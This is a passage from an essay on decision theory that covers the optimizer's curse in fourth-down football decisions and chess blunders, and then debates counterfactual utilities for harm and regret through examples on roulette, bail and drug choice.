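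Ben-Haim asks where the prior probabilities would come from. The manager may have no record of similar options, and if she guesses badly at m or the spread of true values, the correction could make matters worse. He suggests setting a minimum acceptable result and choosing the option whose estimate could be most wrong without falling below it. In one version, we subtract the minimum from the estimate and divide by the size of the error. With a minimum of 100 days, the appointment system scores 30/20 = 1.5 and evening opening scores 20/5 = 4, so evening opening is safer. With a minimum of 118, the appointment system scores higher, at 0.6 against 0.4. This method needs no prior, but the choice depends on where we set the minimum, and we are no longer looking for the option with the highest value.

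### Fourth down in American football

Sport is a good place to test whether people choose optimally, because the goal is clear and the records are detailed. In American football, a team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. On the fourth, it usually kicks, either to score a field goal worth three points or to send the ball far down the field (a punt). It can also "go for it", or try to gain the remaining yards. If this fails, the opponents take over where the play ended.

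Romer (2006), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, compared these options. The figures here come from a 2005 version of the paper. Romer used 732 games from the 1998 to 2000 seasons, and looked at the first quarter, when teams have little reason to worry about the clock. He first estimated the value of having the ball at each point on the field:

value of a situation = average of (points scored before the next situation + value of the next situation).

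Points for the opponents count as negative, and so does the value of the next situation if they have the ball. Teams rarely went for it on fourth down, so Romer estimated the value of doing so from 4,733 third-down plays. He then compared it with the value of kicking.

Teams kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs where going for it was better, but went for it on only 9 of the 1,604 where kicking was better. The clearest case is a fourth down two yards from the opponents' goal line, where teams kicked all nine times. A field goal is almost certain to bring three points, and a team has about a 45% chance of a touchdown, worth seven. The immediate points are about equal on average, but if the attempt at a touchdown fails, the opponents start next to their own goal line. Counting what happens after the play, going for it is worth about 3.7 points and kicking about 2.4. Going for it would be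 worthwhile even with an 18% chance of success.

Teams kicked in 959 cases where going for it looked better, and their average estimated shortfall was 0.35 points. Romer estimates that better decisions on fourth down throughout the game would win a team about one extra game every three seasons.

Because of the optimizer's curse, 0.35 is probably somewhat too high, since the average includes only cases where the estimated gain from going for it was positive. Teams nearly always kicked, so whenever an error made going for it look better, Romer's method was likely to count the kick as a mistake. The bias is probably modest, because he smoothed his estimates across neighbouring parts of the field, which removes much of the noise. The margin for kicks from two yards out is too large for this bias to explain.

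On 512 fourth downs in their own half where Romer's analysis favoured going for it, teams did so only 7 times. Coaches know things that the averages leave out, such as the weather and how well their players are doing, but that information would have to favour kicking almost every time to explain this pattern. Caution about points doesn't explain it either, since Romer estimates that early in a game seven points raise the chance of winning 2.4 times as much as three points do. Goff and Locke (2019), in *Revisiting Romer*, generally confirmed his finding with data from 2002 to 2013.

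### When the data can't identify the best option

More recent models estimate the chance of winning directly. Analysts publish recommendations from these models during games, often without saying how uncertain the recommendations are. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023), in *Analytics, have some humility*, argue that there is less evidence behind the estimates than there seems to be. Their data include 229,635 first-down plays, but these come from only 4,101 games, and every play in a game has the same final result.

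Brill and colleagues measured the uncertainty with a method called the bootstrap. They made 101 artificial histories of football by drawing games at random from the real data, with repeats allowed, and then drawing stretches of play within each game in the same way. They refitted the whole model to each history and counted how often the refitted models recommended the same decision.

In one 2023 game, a popular model rated going for it on fourth down as a "strong" choice that raised the chance of winning by 3.6 percentage points. Brill and colleagues' model estimated the gain at 1.1 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −4 to +5, and a field goal attempt came out ahead in 44% of the refitted models.

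A recommendation counts as confident if at least 83% of the refitted models agree with it, and uncertain if fewer than 67% do. For all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, 48% of the recommendations were confident and 27% were uncertain. These figures still understate the uncertainty, because all the refitted models share the same simplifications. For example, they measure the distance to go in whole yards, although a team with a few inches to go has a better chance of converting than one with a full yard.

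Coaches still look too cautious when we count only the confident cases. They made the right choice 91% of the time when they should have kicked, but only 49% of the time when they should have gone for it. Teams now go for it more often, and their success rate has not fallen.

Brill and colleagues conclude that when the best decision is uncertain, analysts shouldn't criticise a coach's choice or even recommend one. They seem right about criticism, since the estimated shortfall may be mostly noise. Their case against recommendations is less convincing, because the coach has to choose. If she has no other information, she may as well follow a slight estimated advantage, as long as nobody treats it as proof that the other option was wrong.

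### Chess positions with a known answer

In some chess endgames, we can measure a shortfall without estimating it. Computers work backwards from finished positions, such as checkmates, to find how every earlier position ends if both sides play perfectly. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) report that complete tables existed for every position with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns. They used the six-piece tables, which were more manageable.

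Let a win be worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1 to the player whose turn it is. Under best play, the value of her position is the value of her best move. If we use this as the baseline, then

change(move) = V(move) − V(best move) = −shortfall(move).

No move can have a positive change. Even a brilliant winning move only keeps a win that was already available, so its change is zero, and a move that fails to keep the best available result has a negative change. Carlson's best-alternative baseline for harm also ruled out positive changes.

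A move can have a positive change if we compare it with how players of the same strength usually do. Suppose a player has one winning move, all her other moves lead to a draw, and players of her strength find the win 60% of the time. If a win counts as 1, a draw counts as 0, and both sides play perfectly afterwards, the baseline is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The winning move then has a change of +0.4, and a drawing move has a change of −0.6. Their shortfalls from the best move are still 0 and 1.

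We could also change the standard of value to allow for the opponent's mistakes. Suppose two moves both lead to a draw under best play, but the opponent will lose 20% of the time after the first and 5% after the second. The moves are then worth 0.2 and 0.05, so the second has a shortfall of 0.15, although neither is a mistake according to the tables. Anderson and colleagues mention such "softer" blunders, but count a move as a blunder only if it turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, under best play.

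### What predicts a blunder

Anderson and colleagues used about 200 million games from an amateur website, which contained 24.6 million suitable decisions, and about a million games from international tournaments, which contained 880,000. They left out positions that were already lost, where a blunder is impossible.

The best simple guide to whether a player would blunder was the share of her legal moves that were blunders. The data roughly fit a model in which a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. If b of her n moves are blunders, then

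chance of a blunder = b / [c × (n − b) + b].

The best fit for c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. With 20 legal moves, the model gives:

| Blunders among the 20 moves | Amateur | Tournament player |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 1% |
| 18 | 38% | 8% |

Stronger players blundered less often overall, but the position mattered more than the player. One comparison looked at amateurs rated 1200 who had 5 to 8 seconds left, in positions where 40% of the possible moves were blunders. They blundered less often than amateurs rated 1800 who had 42 to 58 seconds left, in positions where 80% of the possible moves were blunders. A gap of 600 points is large, since a player rated just 400 points above her opponent can expect to score about 0.91 points a game, where a win is 1 and a draw 0.5. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

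Players who spent longer on a move were also more likely to blunder. This doesn't show that thinking is harmful, because people probably think longer when they don't know what to do.

A raw count of mistakes is therefore a poor way to compare decision-makers who face different problems. It also ignores the size of each shortfall. On the scale above, turning a win into a loss falls short by twice as much as turning it into a draw, but both count as one blunder.

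### Complex moves and satisfactory ones

Some winning moves are harder to recognise than others. In *Complexity and Choice*, Salant and Spenkuch (2022) measured a move's complexity by how long the winning side would need to force checkmate if the other side resisted as long as possible. Their data cover nearly a quarter of a million experienced players on the website Lichess, who made about 227 million choices among 4.6 billion possible moves.

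When the route to checkmate was two steps longer, players chose a winning move 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points less often, a fall of 10% to 24% relative to the average rate. But they chose losing moves more often when those moves were complex.

Salant and Spenkuch explain this with a model of satisficing, or settling for an option that seems good enough. A player considers the moves in random order and takes the first one whose value seems to exceed a threshold between a draw and a win. The more complex a move is, the larger her error in judging it. She may therefore reject a complex winning move or accept a complex losing one.

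A player who estimated the value of every move and picked the highest estimate should choose complex winning moves more often than simple ones. All winning moves are worth the same, but estimates for complex moves have larger errors, so those moves are more likely to get the highest estimate, as in the optimizer's curse. In the data, simple winning moves are more popular, which is evidence for satisficing, although a preference for quick wins could produce some of the same pattern.

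Every winning move here has a shortfall of zero, so a player who settles for a satisfactory move falls short of the best only if she misjudges it. Titled players, such as grandmasters, made clearly fewer mistakes than others only when even the simplest winning move was fairly complex. Extra time also helped titled players more than it helped others.

Players' choices also depend on the other moves available. Replacing one losing move with a drawing one made players fail to choose a winning move 0.84 percentage points more often, a 14% increase over the average rate, presumably because a draw is easier to mistake for a win. But the number of available moves had almost no effect once Salant and Spenkuch accounted for the shares of winning, drawing and losing moves.

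### Ruling out options before trying them

For most decisions, we have no table of each option's result, and trying every option may be slow or expensive. We can sometimes rule out options in advance because we know what affects what, even if we don't know how strongly. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives a small example with two factors that an agent can control.

Suppose a hospital manager can set which of two guidelines doctors follow and fix which of two drugs every patient gets. She can also leave either one alone, so she has 3 × 3 = 9 options. The guideline affects recovery only through the choice of drug. The patient's type, which the doctors can see but the manager can't, affects both the drug they choose and whether the patient recovers.

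1. If she fixes the drug, the guideline no longer matters. The four options that set both factors are therefore equivalent to options that set only the drug, which leaves five.
2. If she leaves both factors alone, some doctors will follow one guideline and some the other, for reasons unrelated to their patients' recovery. The result is an average of what the two guidelines would achieve. An average can't be higher than the better of the two, so she can drop this option as well, which leaves four.

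The remaining options are the two guidelines and the two drugs. At least one of them is optimal, however strong the effects are, so removing the other options doesn't change the shortfall of any decision.

She can't also drop the guidelines, even though the drug affects patients more directly. Suppose half the patients need one drug and half need the other. One guideline tells doctors to give each patient the drug they need, and the other tells them to give the wrong one. Everyone recovers under the first guideline, and nobody does under the second. Giving everyone the same drug cures only half of them, because it prevents the doctors from using what they know about each patient. In Park and Lee's own version of the example, setting the first factor correctly also always succeeds, while fixing the second succeeds half the time.

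With fewer options, the manager needs fewer trials and makes fewer estimates that could be too high by chance. If all the options were equally good and the errors were independent, the highest of nine estimates would be too high by 1.48 standard deviations on average, and the highest of four by 1.03.

The method depends on correct assumptions about what affects what. Suppose doctors currently choose the guideline that suits each patient, so that the patient's type affects the guideline too. Letting doctors keep choosing could then be better than imposing either guideline on everyone, and the second step would have removed the best option. Data on past cases often fit several causal structures. Park and Lee's search therefore keeps every set of factors worth controlling under at least one structure that fits. This leaves more options to try, but they still include at least one of the best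 if the true structure is among those considered.

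## Whether the outcomes of rejected options should count in a decision's value

So far, the value of an option has depended only on what happens when the agent takes it. A utility of this kind is called a standard utility. Some statisticians and economists use a counterfactual utility, which also depends on what the rejected options would have produced.

Suppose two patients take a new drug and die. The first would have died on the old drug too, but the second would have lived. A standard utility gives both deaths the same score, but a counterfactual utility can give the second death a lower one, because the new drug killed that patient.

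### Harm and regret

In medicine, the usual reason for scoring decisions this way is the maxim "first, do no harm". A doctor may think it worse to kill a patient with a new treatment than to let one die by keeping the old one. She might count a death that the new treatment causes as −1 and a life that it saves as only +0.5. This scoring uses the old treatment as the baseline for harm, one of several baselines that philosophers have proposed.

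Another reason is regret. In 1982 David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed that people dislike finding out that another option would have paid more, and enjoy finding out that it would have paid less. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, give Bell's version. If an option pays x and the other would have paid y, its value is

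x + 1 − e^(−λ(x − y)),

where λ is a positive number. Missing out on some amount lowers the value by more than beating the other option by the same amount raises it, and the penalty grows very quickly with the amount missed.

This formula can explain a well-known pattern of choices. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No standard utility that depends only on the money fits both choices. If getting nothing is worth 0, the first choice implies that $3,000 is worth more than 80% as much as $4,000, and the second implies that it is worth less than 80% as much.

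With regret, the two choices differ. In the first, the gamble carries the larger possible regret, because it might pay nothing when the person could have had $3,000. In the second, the $3,000 ticket does, because it might pay nothing when the other ticket would have paid $4,000. If λ is 0.003 and the lotteries are independent, the values are:

| Choice | $4,000 gamble | $3,000 option |
|---|---|---|
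| 80% chance or certainty | 1,580 | 2,985 |
| 20% chance or 25% chance | −820 | −23,664 |

The formula gets both choices right by treating a missed $4,000 like a loss of about $163,000. Smaller values of λ also work, down to about 0.0023, but even then a missed $4,000 counts like a loss of more than $10,000. Regret may well influence such choices, but an effect this strong is hard to believe.

### A safer gun with a lower score

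Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, show what can go wrong with the doctor's scores. Suppose you must play a game of Russian roulette that kills one player in six, and someone offers to let you switch to a game that kills one in seven. Whether you would survive one game is independent of whether you would survive the other. Switching counts as the new treatment, so a life saved by switching has half the weight of a life lost by switching.

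| What would happen | Probability | Score for switching |
|---|---|---|
| You live in either game | 5/6 × 6/7 = 30/42 | 0 |
| You die in either game | 1/6 × 1/7 = 1/42 | 0 |
| You live only if you switch | 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 | +0.5 |
| You live only if you don't switch | 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 | −1 |

Switching scores 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −2/42 = −1/21 on average, and staying scores 0. The safer game therefore scores lower, although anyone who wants to live should obviously switch. Switching would score higher only if a life saved had more than 5/6 of the weight of a life lost.

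Sarvet and Stensrud argue in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) that this problem is general and that, when the outcome is death, more people will usually die under a policy that is optimal by a counterfactual standard than under one chosen by average results. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), they add that people will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings whether they accept or reject counterfactual definitions of harm. In the roulette case, the two approaches agree if lives saved and lives lost have equal weight, because the score then equals the gain in the chance of survival, 1/42.

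Gelman and Mikhaeil prefer to keep the unequal weights but apply them to your chance of survival, much as Hájek replaces counterfactuals with chances. They treat this chance as the outcome because nothing about you determines whether the chamber is loaded. Switching to the safer game then raises your outcome from 5/6 to 6/7 and harms nobody. The gain is 1/42, and half of that is 1/84, so the safer game now scores higher than the deadlier one.

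Gelman and Mikhaeil don't apply this remedy when the outcomes are fixed facts about people. Suppose the current antidote for a deadly snakebite fails only for the sixth of the population with a certain gene, and a new one fails only for the seventh with a different, unrelated gene. The numbers are the same as in roulette, but switching would kill particular people whom the old antidote would have saved. They think there could be reasons to keep the old antidote. That view has some appeal as public policy, but it is harder to accept for a single patient whose genes nobody knows, since he has no obvious reason to care whether his survival depends on a gene or a spinning cylinder.

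Something besides whether outcomes are fixed seems to matter. In another of their examples, a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could instead lose those whose number is divisible by 7. Each customer's outcome is fixed, but they suggest that it could make sense to use chances here too, because nothing relevant distinguishes the two groups.

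Koch and colleagues object that the remedy is ambiguous. Let p be the chance of survival in the old game and q the chance in the new one. For roulette, "half of any gain, minus all of any loss" gives 1/84, but the formula 0.5 × (1 − p) × q − p × (1 − q) gives −1/21. The two formulas agree whenever p and q are 0 or 1, so the doctor's original scores don't settle which to use. Koch and colleagues also point out that the first formula can remove the asymmetry the remedy was meant to save. If everyone has the same chances, it always favours the option with the higher chance of survival, however much extra weight harm has. The weights still matter if a treatment raises some patients' chances and lowers others'.

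### The same numbers in a bail hearing

Koch and colleagues also deny that the original result is always absurd. Suppose 5/6 of the people a judge releases before trial avoid rearrest, and 6/7 would if the judge required cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 6/42 of people, or about 14%, and causes one for 5/42, or about 12%. A judge who thinks the state should be slow to coerce people may give the 12% more weight than the 14%, and release everyone. The scores are the same as in roulette, but this judge doesn't seem irrational.

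This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the roulette example discredits unequal weights everywhere, but it doesn't show that the judge needs a counterfactual utility. She could use a standard utility that subtracts a fixed amount for requiring bail, which Koch and colleagues also mention. Bail reduces rearrests by only 1/42 per person, so release is the better choice if that amount is more than about 2.4% of the amount subtracted for a rearrest. A fixed deduction seems to fit the objection to bail at least as well, because everyone who has to post bail faces the expense and the risk of jail, whatever they would have done otherwise.

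### Consistency over potential outcomes

Gelman and Mikhaeil also made a more theoretical charge, which is that counterfactual utilities violate the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down for rational preferences between gambles. There are four. Two are completeness and transitivity, which any ranking needs before numbers can represent it. For gambles p, q and r, the other two are:

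- Independence: if p is better than q, then a chance of p, with r otherwise, is better than the same chance of q, with r otherwise.
- Continuity: if p is better than q, and q than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture is worse.

Koch and colleagues answer by redefining the gambles so that each possible outcome specifies the option the agent took and the results that all the options would have had, including the rejected ones. They prove that a person's preferences over these gambles satisfy the four axioms if and only if she ranks the gambles by the average of some counterfactual utility. The proof applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to these fuller descriptions of outcomes.

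If we describe gambles only by the results that actually happen, the same preferences can break the axioms, as the choices that Kahneman and Tversky reported do. A 20% chance of $4,000 is a 25% chance of playing a gamble with an 80% chance of $4,000, and a 25% chance of $3,000 is a 25% chance of getting $3,000 for certain. By independence, anyone who prefers the certain $3,000 to the 80% gamble should also prefer the 25% chance of $3,000 to the 20% chance of $4,000, but most people don't. The fuller description also records which gamble the person took, so getting nothing is a different outcome in each, and independence doesn't require the two choices to match.

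The theorem shows that the preferences are consistent, but not that they are sensible. Someone who prefers the deadlier game of roulette satisfies all four axioms over potential outcomes. Koch and colleagues show that adding a fifth axiom, which says the results of rejected options are irrelevant, leaves only standard utilities. A player who cares only about surviving should accept that axiom, but a doctor who cares about not killing people may reject it. Koch and colleagues leave this choice to the decision-maker because they don't think statisticians should tell people which utility to have.

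### Three treatments in a circle

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) argue that minimising harm can lead from one option to the next in a circle. In their hypothetical example, a patient has latent tuberculosis, and doctors can leave it untreated or prescribe strong or weak antibiotics. The table ranks the results from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Treatment | Worse result | Better result |
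|---|---|---|
| None | Death (1), for 1/6 of patients | Still latent (4), for 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant disease (2), for 1/2 | Cure with side effects (5), for 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant disease (3), for 5/6 | Cure without side effects (6), for 1/6 |

The doctors switch to a new treatment if at least as many patients would do better on it as would do worse.

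1. Strong antibiotics are worse than no treatment only for patients who would get extensively drug-resistant disease from them. That is at most half of the patients, so the doctors switch to strong antibiotics.
2. Weak antibiotics are worse than strong ones only for patients whom the strong ones would cure. That is again at most half, so the doctors switch to weak antibiotics.
3. Without treatment, 5/6 of patients would still have latent disease, and with weak antibiotics, 5/6 would get multidrug-resistant disease. At least 2/3 of patients must be in both groups, and they would all have been better off untreated.

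Each switch followed the rule, but the doctors have ended up with a treatment that is worse than no treatment for at least two thirds of patients. Under the rule, they would now stop treatment and start again.

Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utilities instead, which can't lead in a circle because averages are numbers. If we use the ranks as utilities, all three treatments average 3.5, so they tie. The doctors' rule also ignores how much better or worse a patient does. It gives the same weight to a patient whom weak antibiotics save from death as to one whose disease they make slightly worse.

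According to Koch and colleagues, the circle disappears when each treatment is described together with its alternative. "Strong antibiotics when the alternative is no treatment" and "strong antibiotics when the alternative is weak antibiotics" have different sets of potential outcomes, so they are different things to rank. This is correct, but it doesn't help a doctor who has to choose one of the three treatments. It also wouldn't help a patient who paid a small fee for each switch, since he would soon be back on his first treatment with less money.

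A better reply, which they also give, is to score all three options together. For example, an option's score could be the average number of the other two that it beats. If the outcomes are independent, giving no treatment scores 1.11, strong antibiotics 1.00 and weak antibiotics 0.89. This is a proper ranking, and giving no treatment comes first. But without weak antibiotics on the list, strong antibiotics would beat giving no treatment by 0.58 to 0.42. So the ranking of two options depends on whether there is a third. Ranking by shortfall doesn't have this problem, because adding an option never changes the order of the existing ones.

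Koch and colleagues also state when comparing options in pairs can never produce a cycle, whatever the gambles and however their results are related. The utility must be the value of the result the agent gets, plus a term that is the same whichever of the two options she takes. Shortfall meets this condition because it subtracts the value of her result from the value of the better of the two results, which, like a fixed baseline, is the same for both options. The doctor's scores for harm and Bell's formula for regret do not meet it.

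### Which counterfactual utilities data can reveal

Even someone who is sure that harm deserves extra weight may be unable to tell which option has the higher score. Suppose a trial finds that 5/6 of patients survive with an old treatment and 6/7 with a new one. Let k be the share who would live only with the old treatment. The share who would live only with the new one must then be k + 1/42, so the new treatment's score is

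0.5 × (k + 1/42) − k = 1/84 − k/2.

The roulette example assumed independence, which makes k equal to 5/42. But a trial doesn't reveal k. The reasoning that bounded the shares a treatment saves and kills only limits k to between 0 and 1/7, so the score could be anything from 1/84 to −5/84. A cautious doctor could go by the worst case and keep the old treatment, but Koch and colleagues warn that this approach can be too conservative or fail to recommend anything.

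The problem disappears if the utility is additive, meaning a sum of separate terms, one for the result of each option. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so we only need to know how often each result follows each option, which we can learn from a randomised trial. Koch and Imai prove in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) that, when unconfoundedness holds, additive utilities are also the only ones whose averages the data always determine. The doctor's scores are not additive, because whether a death counts as harm depends on two results together.

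When there are only two options, an additive utility never changes the choice in a way that a standard one couldn't. Suppose taking option 1 scores f₁(y₁) + g₁(y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the results of the two options, and taking option 2 scores f₂(y₂) + g₂(y₁). Then

score of option 1 − score of option 2 = [f₁(y₁) − g₂(y₁)] − [f₂(y₂) − g₁(y₂)].

Each bracket contains the result of only one option, so we can use the brackets as standard utilities and get the same ranking.

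With three or more options, this is no longer true. Here is a medical version of an abstract example from Koch and colleagues. Surgery always cures the patient. It scores 1 if a mild drug would have failed, and 0 if the drug would have worked, because the surgery was then unnecessary. Radiotherapy works half the time and scores 1 when it does, so it averages 0.5. If the drug works for a quarter of patients, surgery averages 0.75 and is better than radiotherapy. If the drug works for three quarters, surgery averages 0.25 and is worse. No standard utility can produce this reversal, since the results of surgery and radiotherapy are the same in both cases.

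### Regret in bail decisions

In their study of bail in Utah, Imai and colleagues used additive utilities to include regret when evaluating judges' decisions. A judge could release a person without bail, set low or high cash bail, or remand the person in custody. The person might then be rearrested or not. A standard utility needs eight numbers, one for each combination of decision and result. An unrestricted counterfactual utility needs 64, because each of the four decisions could go with any of 16 patterns of results. The additive version in the study needs only 16.

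For example, suppose a judge remands someone who is rearrested after release, but who would not have been rearrested after any of the other three decisions. The score includes the cost of custody, the cost of the crime and a separate regret for each of the three decisions that would have turned out better.

The estimates in the study are for a simpler choice between release and cash bail. A rearrest after release costs 1. Bail itself costs c, and a rearrest after bail costs e. If the judge requires bail for someone who would not have been rearrested after release, the score falls by a further r. If the judge releases someone who would not have been rearrested after bail, it falls by r × e. Let p be a person's chance of rearrest after release and q the chance after bail. By adding up the averages, we find that bail is the better decision when

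p − e × q > [c + r × (1 − e)] / (1 + r).

Both chances can be estimated, so the judge doesn't need to know which people would have been rearrested either way. Suppose p is 0.4, q is 0.3, c is 0.2 and e is 0.5. The left side is then 0.25. Without regret, the right side is 0.2, so the judge should require bail. If r is 0.5, the right side rises to 0.3, so the judge should release the person.

Regret doesn't always favour release. If a rearrest costs just as much after bail (e = 1) and bail costs 0.12, the left side is 0.1. The right side is 0.12 without regret but 0.08 if r is 0.5, so regret now favours bail. There is still a penalty for unnecessary bail, but there is also one for releasing someone who would have stayed out of trouble after bail.

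Imai and colleagues tried values of r from 0 to 1 with many combinations of the two costs, to find the values for which they could be confident that judges did better with a risk score than without one. Raising r from 0 to 0.1 tended to widen the range of costs for which the risk score helped, because judges who saw it were more lenient on average. At higher values of r this effect weakened, because the penalty for release also grew.

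They also searched for the best rule that uses at most two questions in a row about each case. For missed court dates with r at 0.1, the best rule required much less cash bail than judges did when a missed date after bail counted as a substantial loss. An ordinary risk score leaves out that loss because it estimates only what would happen after release.

The researchers chose all these values to illustrate the method, so the results don't show which decisions Utah's judges should have made. The study also doesn't test the most distinctive feature of additive utilities, which is that regret can lead to recommendations that no standard utility would give. With only two decisions, a standard utility with different values could give the same recommendations, as the formula for when to require bail shows. Testing for this difference would require estimates for all four decisions.

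### Comparing each option with its alternatives

In *Expected comparative utility theory*, Robert (2024) proposes another way to count the rejected options. An option's comparative utility in a given state of the world is its utility minus that of its best alternative in that state. Robert thinks an agent should choose the option with the highest average comparative utility.

This differs from shortfall only in how it treats the best option in a given state. That option always has a shortfall of zero, but Robert compares it only with the others, so it also gets credit for its lead over the runner-up. Minimising the average shortfall always agrees with maximising expected utility, as he notes, but his own theory does not always do so.

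The theories agree when there are only two options. In one of his examples, a 1% chance of 1,500 has an expected utility of 15 and a 2% chance of 700 has one of 14, so their comparative utilities are +1 and −1. The theories can disagree in a variant of the case of Jill and her three drugs, where B and C are equally likely to be the cure and the wrong one does nothing instead of killing the patient.

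| Drug | Utility if B is the cure | Utility if C is the cure | Expected utility | Expected comparative utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | −4 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 5 | −3 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 5 | −3 |

If B is the cure, it is 4 ahead of A, and if C is the cure, B is 10 behind C, so B averages −3. By the same reasoning, C also averages −3. Drug A is 4 behind the cure in either case, so it averages −4. On Robert's theory, Jill should therefore prescribe B or C, although A does more good on average.

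Robert accepts that expected utility determines which options it is rational to prefer, but argues that we need a separate measure of how worthy of choice an option is. So it seems that Jill should prefer to prescribe A but should not prescribe it. As with Carlson's dartboards, the problem comes from giving each option its own baseline. If drug C were unavailable, A would score +1 and B −1, so Jill should then prescribe A.

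She should also prescribe A if the pharmacy stocked generic copies of both B and C. Neither drug would then have a lead when it was the cure, because its copy would work just as well, so both would fall to −5. Yet the copies wouldn't cure anyone the originals wouldn't.
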